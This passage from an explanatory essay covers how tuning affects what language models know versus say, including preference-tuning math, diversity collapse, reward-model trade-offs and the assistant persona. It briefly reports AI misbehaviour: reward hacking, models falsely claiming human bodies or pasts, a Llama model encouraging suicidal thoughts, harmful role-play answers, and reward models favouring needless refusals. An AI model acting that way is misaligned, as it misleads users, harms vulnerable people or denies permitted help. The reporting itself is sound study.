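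Most of these experiments used fairly small models, because outsiders cannot inspect the internal states of the leading commercial ones. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, avoided this problem by using only the models' answers. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A fact counted as *encoded* if the model could supply it when given the preceding part of the article. It counted as *known* if the model could answer four questions about it without that text, including two in the reverse direction.

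GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but they could not recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly. The definitions exaggerate the gap somewhat, because a fact counts as encoded after one success but as unknown if the model fails one question in four. But the difficulty with recall looks real, because the models also did worse on the reverse questions when they had to produce the answer, and no worse when they could choose it from a list.

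Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may be enough to bring out much hidden knowledge, as Jo's prompt brought out the car wash answer by making Claude set out the situation first. If so, "hidden" is a matter of degree, and how much hidden knowledge a study finds depends on how hard the researchers try to get the answers by ordinary means.

### Judging a sentence and producing one

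People follow many grammatical rules that they could not state, which is a familiar example of tacit knowledge. Researchers can compare what a model tends to write with its answers to questions about writing. Hu and Levy (2023) did this in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, using pairs of sentences such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". One test compares the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences. Another asks the model which is the better English sentence and compares the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2".

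A model could give "Every child has studied" a far higher probability than the other version, and so hardly ever write that one, but still pick the wrong number when asked. To answer correctly, it must know the rule about verbs, treat the two sentences as things to judge, and connect its judgement to a number.

Hu and Levy tested six models and found that measuring a model's probabilities directly nearly always gave better results than asking it questions. The two methods also agreed less the further the question was from plain next-word prediction. They concluded that a wrong answer to a question about grammar does not show that the model lacks the rule. Linguists make a similar distinction between *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and *performance*, what the speaker does with it on a particular occasion.

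Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, later repeated the comparison between reading a model's probabilities and asking it directly, with 21 models and about a thousand sentence pairs. Both methods gave high accuracy, but they often differed on which pairs the model got right. Agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters scored higher when judged by their probabilities, and larger ones scored higher when asked.

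Song and colleagues also found that a model's stated judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model, such as one trained in the same way from a different random start. When a model answers a question about grammar, then, it seems to use knowledge it acquired separately from the preferences that guide its writing, somewhat like a person who has read a grammar book. The researchers point out that their results do not rule out self-knowledge in other models, such as larger commercial ones.

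Asking a model can even reveal more than its probabilities do. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 chat models on emphasis. If Sarah was considering a green shirt and bought a red one, it is natural to say that she didn't buy the GREEN shirt, and odd to say that she didn't buy the green SHIRT. Judged by the probabilities they gave the sentences, all the models beat chance, and small models scored higher this way than when asked. But some of the larger Gemma 4 models did much better when asked to choose between the two sentences, and the best of them reached 95.3%.

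Pasternak suggests that models seldom emphasise words in this way unprompted, so both sentences are unlikely outputs and comparing their probabilities tells us less. To test this, it marked the emphasis with random strings of symbols, which no model would normally write. Accuracy fell more when measured by comparing probabilities than when measured by asking the model. So when someone uses probabilities to look for hidden knowledge in a chat model, a low probability may mean that the model hasn't learned something, or only that tuning has made it unlikely to write in that way.

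### Adding one way and explaining another

People often give a wrong account of how they use a skill, and at least one chat model does the same with arithmetic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a substitute for part of the network out of *features*, components that tend to respond to something a person can name, and followed how the features influenced each other and the answer.

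The model uses two paths at once to add the numbers. One estimates the sum at roughly 92. The other works out only the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to add without such guidance and developed its own method. Polanyi's cyclist similarly rides well with a wrong theory of balance. The school method that the model describes is a correct way to add, but it isn't the one the model used.

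This is a single case, and the substitute network copies the original imperfectly. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. To check their account, they also changed features in the real model and watched what happened to its output.

One of these checks involved a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The feature was active in many texts that don't look like arithmetic, including a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared around 1960, so the model can calculate the year of volume 36 by addition. It predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that both end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

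### Davies's three conditions

Martin Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge, and central to them is a single mechanism that does the same job in many contexts. They require more than behaviour that fits a rule, but less than a rule written out in the system. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* explains the conditions with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin".

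The most basic condition, which Davies calls *semantic description*, is that the system's inputs and outputs must stand for something. Language models meet this condition easily because their inputs and outputs are sentences about things such as the Eiffel Tower.

The main condition, *causal systematicity*, is that inputs that share a pattern of meaning must get their outputs through a shared cause inside the network. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" should both lead to "Paris" through the same component. A network that had memorised every sentence separately would give the same answers without meeting this condition.

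The condition of *syntactic structure* concerns the physical form in which the network represents its input, not grammar. It requires all inputs about the Eiffel Tower to have some property in common, such as a particular pattern of activity, that sends them to the shared component.

These conditions help answer an old objection. The linguist Noam Chomsky held that speakers have tacit knowledge of grammatical rules, and the philosopher W. V. Quine asked how anyone could tell which rules they know, since many different sets of rules fit the same behaviour. Budding answers that researchers can intervene on the network. If its answers about the Eiffel Tower depend on a shared component, changing that component should change all of them, while in a network that had memorised its sentences only one answer would change. Intervention is needed because different methods can produce the same answers,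 as the school method and the model's own method do in the addition example.

Davies denies that neural networks have tacit knowledge on the grounds that they do not meet the condition of syntactic structure. The networks represent a word as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern varies with the context. "Coffee" produces a slightly different pattern in "drinking coffee" than in "a cup of coffee". Inputs about coffee therefore have no single property in common, so nothing ensures that the network handles them in the same way.

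Budding replies that this condition is too strict. Language models represent words as points in a space with many dimensions, where words with similar meanings lie close together. She argues that closeness can substitute for an identical pattern, because it lets the network send similar inputs down the same path. As evidence, she cites experiments by Meng and colleagues in 2022 on GPT-J, an early language model. They edited the component that seemed to store a fact, for instance changing the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome. The model then usually gave the new answer to reworded prompts too, and its answers about other things mostly stayed the same.

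The reply seems reasonable, but it means that nearby points will often, rather than always, lead to the same component, and only experiments can show how often. Budding acknowledges that the edits sometimes failed to carry over or affected unrelated facts. Other researchers later found that editing different places in the network worked about as well, which makes it doubtful that Meng and colleagues had found where the fact was stored.

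Even if the argument succeeds, Davies and Polanyi mean different things by "tacit". The location of the Eiffel Tower is tacit for Davies because nobody can simply read it off the network's weights, but it would be explicit for Polanyi because the model can answer "Paris" when asked. The model's way of adding is closer to tacit in both senses, because one mechanism handles many sums and the model describes that mechanism wrongly.

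### Base and chat models in these studies

Whether any of this comes from assistant training depends on which models the researchers tested.

| Study | Models |
|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues | Three chat models |
| Park and colleagues | Two chat models in the main results |
| Villuri and colleagues | Mostly chat models, with base versions of two of them for a separate analysis |
| Calderon and colleagues | Chat models |
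| Hu and Levy | One base model, four with instruction tuning and one that also had reinforcement learning |
| Song and colleagues | Both, including base and chat versions of the same models |
| Pasternak | 17 chat models |
| Lindsey and colleagues | One chat model |
| *What Do Large Language Models Know?* | GPT-J, a base model |

Most of the gaps were therefore measured only in chat models, and they may have existed before tuning. The large difference between Gemma and Llama in *Inside-Out* suggests that how developers build or train a model affects the gap, but the two models differ in too many ways to identify the cause. The base model that Hu and Levy tested differed in size from the tuned ones, so their results don't isolate the effect of tuning either.

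There are plausible arguments both for and against the idea that chat tuning widens the gap between what a model knows and what it says. Villuri and colleagues point out that preference tuning rewards the answers people like and doesn't directly change the internal states, so it could make the answers diverge from those states. If raters had rewarded agreement, one would expect roughly a model that says YES to everything. On the other hand, Calderon and colleagues think that training after the base stage is a promising way to improve recall, and the models they tested recalled more when they reasoned first. Anthropic's explanation of the addition example doesn't involve assistant training. A base model also learns to imitate written explanations, so it would probably describe the school method too.

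Song and colleagues came closest to comparing base and chat models, though they were testing self-knowledge and not the effects of tuning. A model's stated judgements about grammar matched the probabilities of its base or chat counterpart about as well as they matched its own. The stated judgements therefore did not specifically reflect any changes tuning had made to those probabilities.

Applying the knowledge score K from *Inside-Out* to a chat model and its base model could test this more directly. If tuning hides knowledge, the probe's K should stay about the same while the external scores fall. If tuning erases knowledge, both should fall. If tuning helps a model express what it has learned, the external scores should rise towards the probe's.

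## How preference tuning narrows the range of answers

In 1,000 attempts, Gemma 2 never wrote "Volvo Buses", although a probe of its internal states ranked that answer first. Preference tuning directly changes how likely a model is to write each answer. It makes highly rated answers more likely, and because the probabilities must add up to one, other answers become less likely. Some of these are wrong or dangerous answers that developers want to get rid of, but others may be good answers that sound unusual or that raters mildly dislike.

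### What the training aims for

Preference tuning rewards high scores and penalises moving far from the starting model, because a chat model that chases the score alone can drift into text that exploits the reward model's mistakes. The usual objective combines the two aims:

maximise (average of r(y)) − β × KL(π ‖ π_base)

For a given question, r(y) is the score of answer y, π(y) is the probability that the tuned model writes it, and π_base(y) is the probability that the base model does. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/π_base(y)) over the tuned model's answers. It is zero if tuning has changed nothing, and it grows as the two models' probabilities diverge. The number β sets the size of the penalty for a given divergence. In practice, tuning usually starts from the instruction-tuned model instead of the base model, but the mathematics is the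 same.

At the best solution, r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_base(y)) must have the same value for every answer. If it were higher for one answer than for another, shifting a little probability towards the first would improve the total. Rearranging this gives the optimum, π*:

π*(y) ∝ π_base(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to." The formula multiplies each answer's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score, then divides by a constant so that the probabilities add up to one. If two answers have equal scores, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. If one scores 1 point higher than the other and β is 0.5, tuning multiplies its probability relative to the other's by e², or about 7.4.

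### Why familiar answers gain

This formula makes common answers more common only if they also score higher. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that common answers do score higher, because raters prefer text that sounds familiar, a tendency they call *typicality bias*. Psychologists have long found that people come to like things they have met before, and that easy-to-read statements seem truer and better. A rater comparing two equally good answers may therefore lean towards the more conventional one.

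To put this into the formula, Zhang and colleagues split the score into the answer's real usefulness and a bonus for familiarity:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_base(y)

The base model's own probability serves as the measure of familiarity, since the model learned it from an enormous amount of ordinary text. The number α is the strength of the bias. When this score goes into the optimum, the bonus becomes exp((α/β) log π_base(y)), which is just π_base(y) raised to the power α/β. Combining it with the π_base(y) already there gives

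π*(y) ∝ π_base(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

If α is above zero, the exponent is above 1, and common answers become more likely relative to rare ones even when both are equally useful. Even a reward model that predicted the raters' preferences perfectly would not help, because it would reproduce their bias.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether raters have this bias on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of responses to the same request that had the same correctness rating. The response to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

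The bias looks real, but the estimates of its size are hard to use in the formula because they are based on log-probability per token. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is far larger in magnitude for a long answer. For a reply of several paragraphs, the exponent might be only slightly above 1. Some of the measured bias may also be a reasonable preference for clear writing, which is both easier to predict and more helpful.

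Many developers now use models to do the rating, so it would be worrying if tuning made models favour predictable text more. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this in two open model families by having the base and tuned versions choose the better of two short stories. On the pairs that differed most in predictability, the best estimates of how far tuning moved a judge towards the more predictable story were below 1 percentage point, and the shift could have been about 5 points at most. Tuning did make the judges more sensitive to a story's length and to the order of the two stories. It also made them unreliable at judging which story was more *creative*, and one tuned judge chose a scrambled version of a story's words over the story itself 87% of the time.

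### Four ways to open a jar

Suppose someone asks a model how to open a stuck jar, and the base model has four possible answers: run the lid under hot water, grip it with a rubber glove, tap it with a knife handle, or ask someone stronger. The probabilities in this example are invented. Let α and β both be 0.5, so the exponent is 2.

| Answer | Base model | With typicality bias | With a harmlessness penalty too |
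|---|---|---|---|
| Hot water | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Rubber glove | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Knife handle | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Ask someone | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

To get the middle column, we square the base probabilities, which gives 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01. We then divide each square by their sum, 0.30. Hot water was twice as likely as the knife handle and is now four times as likely. For the last column, raters take 1 point off the knife handle because the answer mentions a knife. That multiplies its share by exp(−1/0.5), or about 0.14. The knife handle started out twice as likely as asking someone and ends up about half as likely.

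Someone who asked the base model ten times would have an 89% chance of seeing the knife handle at least once. Typicality bias alone lowers this chance to 76%, and the penalty lowers it to 19%.

The example assumes that the four answers are equally useful, that there are no others, and that training reaches the optimum. It also treats each answer as a single unit with a bias on its whole probability, which probably exaggerates the effect for long replies. The assumption of equal usefulness matters most. In a kitchen with no hot water, the knife handle is the better advice, and raters who notice this can reward it. If raters had no bias, the knife-handle answer would need to be 0.35 points more useful to match the hot-water answer. With typicality bias it would need 0.69 points, and with the penalty as well, 1.69. Preference tuning can therefore bring out practical knowledge when raters recognise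 it, but the answer has to be much better to outweigh the other pressures.

Researchers disagree about whether the objective itself narrows the answers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimal model gives some probability to every answer that had some in the starting model, and concludes that the model cannot collapse onto a few answers. GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the objective reduces diversity by construction, whichever algorithm carries it out. The proof is correct, but the probability it guarantees can be too small to be useful. With β at 0.1 and no typicality bias, the same 1-point penalty would leave the knife handle in about one in 88,000 answers.

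GX-Chen and colleagues find that tuning typically concentrates probability on a few answers when β is low or when several answers earn the same reward. Equal rewards preserve the base model's ratios, so tuning doesn't make a rare correct answer any more likely relative to a common one. The researchers propose rescaling the rewards so that all high-scoring answers get substantial probability. If they are right, removing the raters' bias would help but wouldn't be enough to prevent the narrowing.

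### When the variety disappears

Zhang and colleagues asked one model for a short story beginning "Without a goodbye," and it wrote three in a row in which a woman called Elara vanished and left her side of the bed cold. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma models tend to use the name Elara, while others tend to use Elias.

To find out which stage of training causes this, Zhang and colleagues had successive versions of Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, continue poems. They scored diversity as 100% minus the average similarity in meaning between a model's outputs. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after instruction tuning and 10.8% after preference tuning. Preference tuning roughly halved the remaining diversity, which is consistent with their theory. But instruction tuning had already removed more than half of the original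 diversity before any rater's preferences were used, so typicality bias in ratings can't explain that loss.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed this up with Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released every intermediate version. The Think version, which reasons at length before answering, learned from about 2.3 million worked examples, all written by two other models. The Instruct version started from Think's first stage and then learned from examples from a wider range of sources. Both then went through preference tuning and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

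| Version | Instruction tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Preference tuning greatly reduced the diversity of Instruct's answers but hardly affected Think's, which had little diversity left to lose. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the choice of training examples largely determines when a model loses diversity, although both versions ended up about equally diverse. Models that went straight from the base version to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks kept 93% of their diversity but were much less accurate than the fully tuned ones.

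Other evidence is mixed on which tuning stage narrows the range of answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a study by Liu in which instruction tuning preserved diversity and preference tuning reduced it. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that an unrelated base model could predict tuned models' stories more easily than those of base models, and nearly all of the difference came with instruction tuning. So preference tuning is one cause of the narrowing, but for some models it is a minor one.

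A narrower range of answers can also be an improvement, if the answers that disappear are wrong. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss of diversity remained when they compared only correct outputs. Less than 10% remained on one programming test, so tuning had mostly removed mistakes there. Around 60% remained on school mathematics, and 83% on a test of following formatting instructions. In creative writing, diversity of meaning fell by 63%, yet a model used as a judge chose the tuned models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time.

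There are several right ways to open a stuck jar, just as there are several good responses to a request for a story, so tuning could plausibly remove good answers. The loss would be easy to miss because a user who asks twice may get the same advice in different words. In the Olmo models, the variety of meaning fell while the variety of wording stayed the same or rose.

### Asking for several answers at once

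Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no further training, which they call *verbalized sampling*. The user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, instead of a single joke. The researchers reason that a narrowed model still gives the most typical response to any prompt, but that the most typical response to a request for a range of answers is a varied set.

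On the poems, this method kept the diversity of the tuned Tulu model at around 30%, about two thirds of the base model's level. Across creative writing tasks, it made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as ordinary prompts did, and larger models gained the most. It also made answers more varied on questions with many correct answers. When asked simply to name a US state, models kept giving California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed states with probabilities, the probabilities were close to how often each state's name appears in a large sample of web text. Nearly all the answers to such questions remained correct.

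Much of the benefit may come from asking for several answers, with or without probabilities. In Zhang and colleagues' study, people rated the diversity of pairs of jokes from 1 to 4. Ordinary prompts scored 1.83, a plain request for five jokes 2.93, and verbalized sampling 3.01. The probabilities made more of a difference for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that, on simple questions, verbalized sampling was no better than a plain request for all the answers, and sometimes worse. With GPT-4o and up to 100 answers per question, the plain request scored 93% for coverage and the original verbalized sampling prompt 78%. Most of that gap came from where the instruction appeared, since a plain request in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, scored only 76%.

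Either way, the user has to know that there is more to ask for. The method also doesn't show which answer on its list suits the situation. A list that includes the knife handle would be enough for the jar, because the user can see what is in the kitchen. But if the list for the car wash contained both "walk" and "drive", the user still wouldn't know which to choose.

### What a score can respond to

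Like CSET's judge of dancing, raters may respond to qualities that nobody could write down as instructions. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of people's judgement is like this. They divide the preferences that people share about a text into three parts:

- The *verifiable* part is what a program can check, such as whether a change to some software makes a failing test pass.
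- The *articulable* part is what people can describe in words for a judge to apply, such as whether a scientific paper compares its method with suitable alternatives.
- The *tacit* part is whatever else people agree on, perhaps the elegance of the paper's presentation.

Personal taste and chance add to these. The researchers collected 317 million judgements on 2.8 million texts from seven fields, including software, mathematics, law, fiction and jokes. They used choices people had already made for their own reasons, such as upvoting a story, accepting a paper or awarding a prize, instead of asking anyone for ratings.

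For each of 42 tasks, they then predicted these choices in three ways. The first predictor used only programs, and the second added written criteria that a language model applied to each text. The third was a language model trained directly on the texts and choices, as a reward model is. Several search algorithms proposed the criteria, and the researchers revised the wording until further changes stopped helping. Each predictor's score is the probability that it ranks a preferred text above one that people did not choose, so random guessing scores 0.5.

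For upvotes on short stories, the written criteria and programs together scored 0.665 and the fully trained model 0.792. The share of the predictable preference that the criteria captured is therefore

(0.665 − 0.5) ÷ (0.792 − 0.5) ≈ 57%

This share was at least 85% for software, mathematics, law and journalism, each taken as a whole, and between 61% and 85% for humour, fiction and the reviewing of scientific papers. The researchers were surprised that written criteria captured about 85% of what predicted the upvotes on jokes, since humour is supposed to be hard to explain.

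The fully trained model may have learned irrelevant cues, such as signs of when a story was posted, so Spangher and colleagues searched for such cues and corrected for them. On the short stories, this lowered the full model's score by about 0.05, and they estimate that a longer search would lower it to 0.73. That is still above the criteria's ceiling of 0.668, but on those figures the criteria would capture about 73% of the preference instead of 57%. Better wording, larger judges and other ways of combining the criteria did not close the gap.

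Even so, the researchers do not claim to have measured tacit knowledge. They have ruled out several other explanations, but what remains could still include patterns that no person would recognise as a reason. Two findings fit Collins's account of collective tacit knowledge. The gap tended to be larger when more people took part in a decision, and written criteria captured more of the choices made by editors and prize juries than of those made by crowds. Two people who compared texts with large and small gaps often described the large-gap texts as clearly written, surprising or new, but found it hard to say what produced these qualities.

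These results matter for tuning because developers increasingly reward models with programs and written principles, which leave the third part out. When the criteria and the full model gave different predictions about which paper would be cited most, the full model was right 4.4 times as often. Spangher and colleagues also used both to choose among stories that language models had written. The full model's picks scored fairly well on the written criteria, but the criteria's picks scored less well with the full model. This suggests that selecting for stated qualities loses some of the unstated ones, though the researchers did not tune a model to test this.

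Rewards learned from people's choices could in principle capture the tacit part of their judgment too. But paid raters follow written instructions, unlike readers who upvote stories for pleasure, and Spangher and colleagues cite evidence that people under observation tend to fall back on preferences they can state. The texts they used also tested taste more than practical sense. For example, a rater can tell that a paragraph about jars reads well without ever having tapped a lid to open one.

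### Two standards in one score

A reward model gives each answer a single number, which has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset of 2022 did the most to establish this pair of standards. For the helpful part, paid workers asked a model for advice or assistance and chose the better of two responses. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful response, judging only by harm.

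Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of the conversations that workers had chosen as the less harmful of two. The model declined or explained the problem acceptably in only 11.8% of them. In 44.5%, the response was harmless because it failed, for instance by repeating the question or printing a string of symbols. The other 43.7% were harmful, but workers chose them because the alternative was worse. A model trained on these choices could learn to favor useless answers.

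The responses came from early models, and leading developers' current data may be much better. But researchers still use the dataset heavily. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, count more than 500 public reward models trained on it. They trained 54 small reward models themselves, some on the dataset's helpful part, some on its harmless part and some on both. They then tested how often each model gave the better of two answers the higher score, which random guessing would do 50% of the time.

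| Test | Helpful only | Harmless only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring a refusal of a dangerous request | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| Preferring a proper answer to a safe request that sounds dangerous | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |
| Preferring the better answer to an easy, ordinary request | 87.4% | 17.8% | 88.4% |
| Rejecting an answer that only looks helpful | 23.5% | 74.3% | 21.4% |

On the two safety tests, the model trained on both parts scored between the others and did well on neither. The bottom row matters more for questions like the car wash one, where advice to walk can look helpful. About three-quarters of the time, the helpfulness model and the combined model each preferred the answer that merely looked good.

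Tanwar and Atanasova think harmlessness training makes a reward model harder to fool, because the harmless-only model did much better on that test. But on easy, ordinary requests, the same model preferred the worse answer more than four times in five. It may simply have learned to give lower scores to whatever looks helpful, which would be unsurprising since many of the preferred answers in its training data were failures.

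The researchers also looked for the conflict inside the models by identifying the neurons (individual units) that were most active for each standard. About half were shared, compared with the 30% expected by chance. Switching off the shared neurons in the combined model lowered its scores by 10 percentage points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests, while switching off the others lowered them by about 1 point or less. When the researchers copied the shared neurons' activity from the helpful-only and harmless-only models into the combined one, the two sets of activity tended to shift its harmlessness results in opposite directions, but this pattern was almost absent on helpfulness tests. The conflict seems genuine in these models, but they are tiny compared with current ones, and a larger network may have enough capacity to handle the two standards separately.

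A reward model like this has no good way to score the suggestion to open a jar with a knife handle. The suggestion is useful but mentions a knife, and the score depends on which of these weighed more in the training data. A person who has opened jars this way knows that the blade never comes near the lid.

### Is the knowledge still there?

The discussion so far concerns what a model is likely to write, not necessarily what it knows. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* hypothesizes that tuning changes how a model retrieves what it has learned, without changing the learned material itself. It reaches this idea by comparing language models with a quite different kind of computer memory.

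The formula for the optimum supports the hypothesis, because anyone who knew the reward could divide out its effect on the tuned probabilities and recover the base model's. In the jar example with typicality bias alone, taking the square roots of 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03 and rescaling them returns 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The formula also implies that preference tuning cannot add an answer to which the starting model gave zero probability. Instruction tuning can add such answers, because its examples can contain new facts.

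Real training only approximates the optimum, so the experiments are stronger evidence. The Olmo base model solved at least 94% of a set of school mathematics problems when given 16 attempts at each, about the same as the tuned versions. On a single attempt, the base model was right 56% of the time and the Think version 93%. The base model already had most of the ability, and tuning made it reliable. Verbalized sampling supports the same conclusion. It restores two thirds of a model's variety through a change of prompt, which would be unlikely if tuning had erased that variety.

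It did not restore the other third, however, and nobody has shown whether that part is gone or only harder to reach. Karouzos and colleagues tried making the Think models answer without reasoning first, to test whether the reasoning was reducing variety. Accuracy fell on the harder tasks, but the variety did not return. They conclude that the collapse is in the model's weights and that no change at the time of use can undo it. The second claim seems too strong given the verbalized sampling results, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

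Locating the collapse in the weights does not refute the hypothesis either, because a neural network has no separate parts for storing and retrieving knowledge. Tuning adjusts the same weights that hold what the model learned. The hypothesis can be tested only for particular pieces of knowledge, and these studies cover poems, the names of states and school mathematics, not the kind of thing people know from handling jars.

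If the hypothesis also holds for practical knowledge, developers have good reason to look for ways to recover that knowledge from the model. The hypothesis offers less help to a cook, who will probably ask only once. At a probability of 0.02, the knife-handle trick appears in an average of one answer out of fifty, and a cook who has never heard of it has no reason to keep asking.

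## What the assistant character keeps a model from saying

Tuning narrows the range of answers a model gives and also fixes the character who gives them. A base model can write as a plumber, a nurse or someone complaining about their knees. After chat tuning, it answers nearly everything as one *assistant character*, who is polite, careful and well informed but has no body. People often write down practical knowledge by describing what they did and how it went, so a character with no such experience to describe may have trouble passing that knowledge on.

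### Many speakers, then one

To predict the next word of a text, a base model must account for who is writing. The same opening words continue differently in a medical leaflet and in an argument on a web forum. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a story the model helped write, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue the story sensibly, the model needs some representation of what each of them wants. The researchers call the characters a model can simulate in this way *personas*.

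Developers can get a rough assistant out of a base model without further training by writing the beginning of a conversation between a person and a helpful assistant and having the model predict the assistant's next line. One early version, from 2021, used fourteen sample conversations as the prompt. Tuning then adjusts the model until the lines it predicts for this character are the ones the developer wants. Marks and colleagues think tuning mostly selects and refines a persona the base model could already simulate. They don't claim the idea is new, and they are unsure how much of a chat model's behaviour it explains.

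An earlier essay, nostalgebraist's *the void* (2025), argues that this character was badly underspecified. A forum poster's writing gives clues to their age, job and temper, which a base model can use to predict what they will say next. The assistant was supposed to be helpful, honest and harmless, which leaves almost everything else about it open. No such assistants existed when the first models were trained, either. The model had to fill the gap with whatever was in its training data, such as fiction about AI and, later, writing about earlier chatbots.

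Developers have since described the character in much more detail. Anthropic's constitution for Claude explains how Claude should act and why, and Marks and colleagues see this partly as an attempt to create a new kind of character for the model to draw on. But a fuller description of the character's values and manners still doesn't give it a past.

When someone asks, "What do you do when you can't sleep?", a forum poster might reply that she gives it twenty minutes and then irons in the spare room with the radio on low, because lying there counting the hours left makes her angry. She might add that herbal tea only gets her up again at three. An assistant has never lain awake, so it cannot truthfully say what it does. It will probably treat the question as a request for advice and suggest keeping regular hours, avoiding screens, getting up after twenty minutes awake, and seeing a doctor if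 the problem continues.

Both replies in this invented example recommend getting up. The poster also explains what lying awake is like and which popular remedy failed her. An assistant could attribute such details to people who sleep badly, but a summary of what many people do tends to keep what they have in common and leave out specifics like the ironing.

The restriction makes sense because a model that answered as if it were the poster would be inventing a spare room. Chat models still sometimes speak as if they were human. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when explaining why humans crave sugar. Another Claude model, running a vending-machine business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person and was wearing a navy blue blazer.

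### Finding the assistant inside the model

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character in the internal states of three open chat models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They instructed each model to play 275 roles, including consultant, jester and ghost, and put the same 240 questions to every role. They averaged the model's internal states over its answers in each role, and did the same for answers it gave as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages:

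Assistant Axis = (average state as the default assistant) − (average state across the played roles)

The further an internal state lies along the Assistant Axis, the more the model is operating as the assistant. The researchers also found the direction along which the roles differed most from one another, leaving the default assistant out of the calculation. This direction was similar to the Assistant Axis in all three models, with bards and ghosts towards one end and reviewers and consultants towards the other. The default assistant was almost at the edge on this direction and nearer the middle on the others.

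Researchers can *steer* a model by adding a multiple of such a direction to its internal states while it writes. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it. When they steered it away from the assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. Told to act as a debugger and steered the same way, it claimed to be Alex Carter, with more than ten years of experience. Steering further tended to produce mystical or theatrical prose. Gemma seldom claimed to be human at any steering strength.

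So a shift in one direction is enough to make the tuned model produce speakers with a past. But Alex Carter's ten years of experience are made up, and the model may also make up what such a speaker learned. The test recorded only whether the model claimed experience, not whether it gave better debugging advice.

This direction seems to have existed in some form before tuning. The researchers took it from chat models and used it to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 and an earlier Llama as those models continued phrases such as "My job is to". Steering made the continuations describe more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The assistant character therefore seems to be based on people who help others professionally. Such people usually write for clients and may leave out what they would tell a colleague or a friend.

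Lu and colleagues also tracked the models through long conversations. Coding and practical how-to questions kept them close to the assistant character, while emotional confessions and questions about the model's own nature drew them away from it. If this holds generally, models stay closest to the assistant character when someone asks how to do something, which is when a practised person's knowledge would be most useful.

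But loosening the character would be risky. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama drifted away from the assistant character and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping the internal states within their normal range along the axis cut harmful answers to role-play tricks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. However, none of these tests measures tacit knowledge, such as what a forum poster knows about sleep.

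### Refusing what only sounds dangerous

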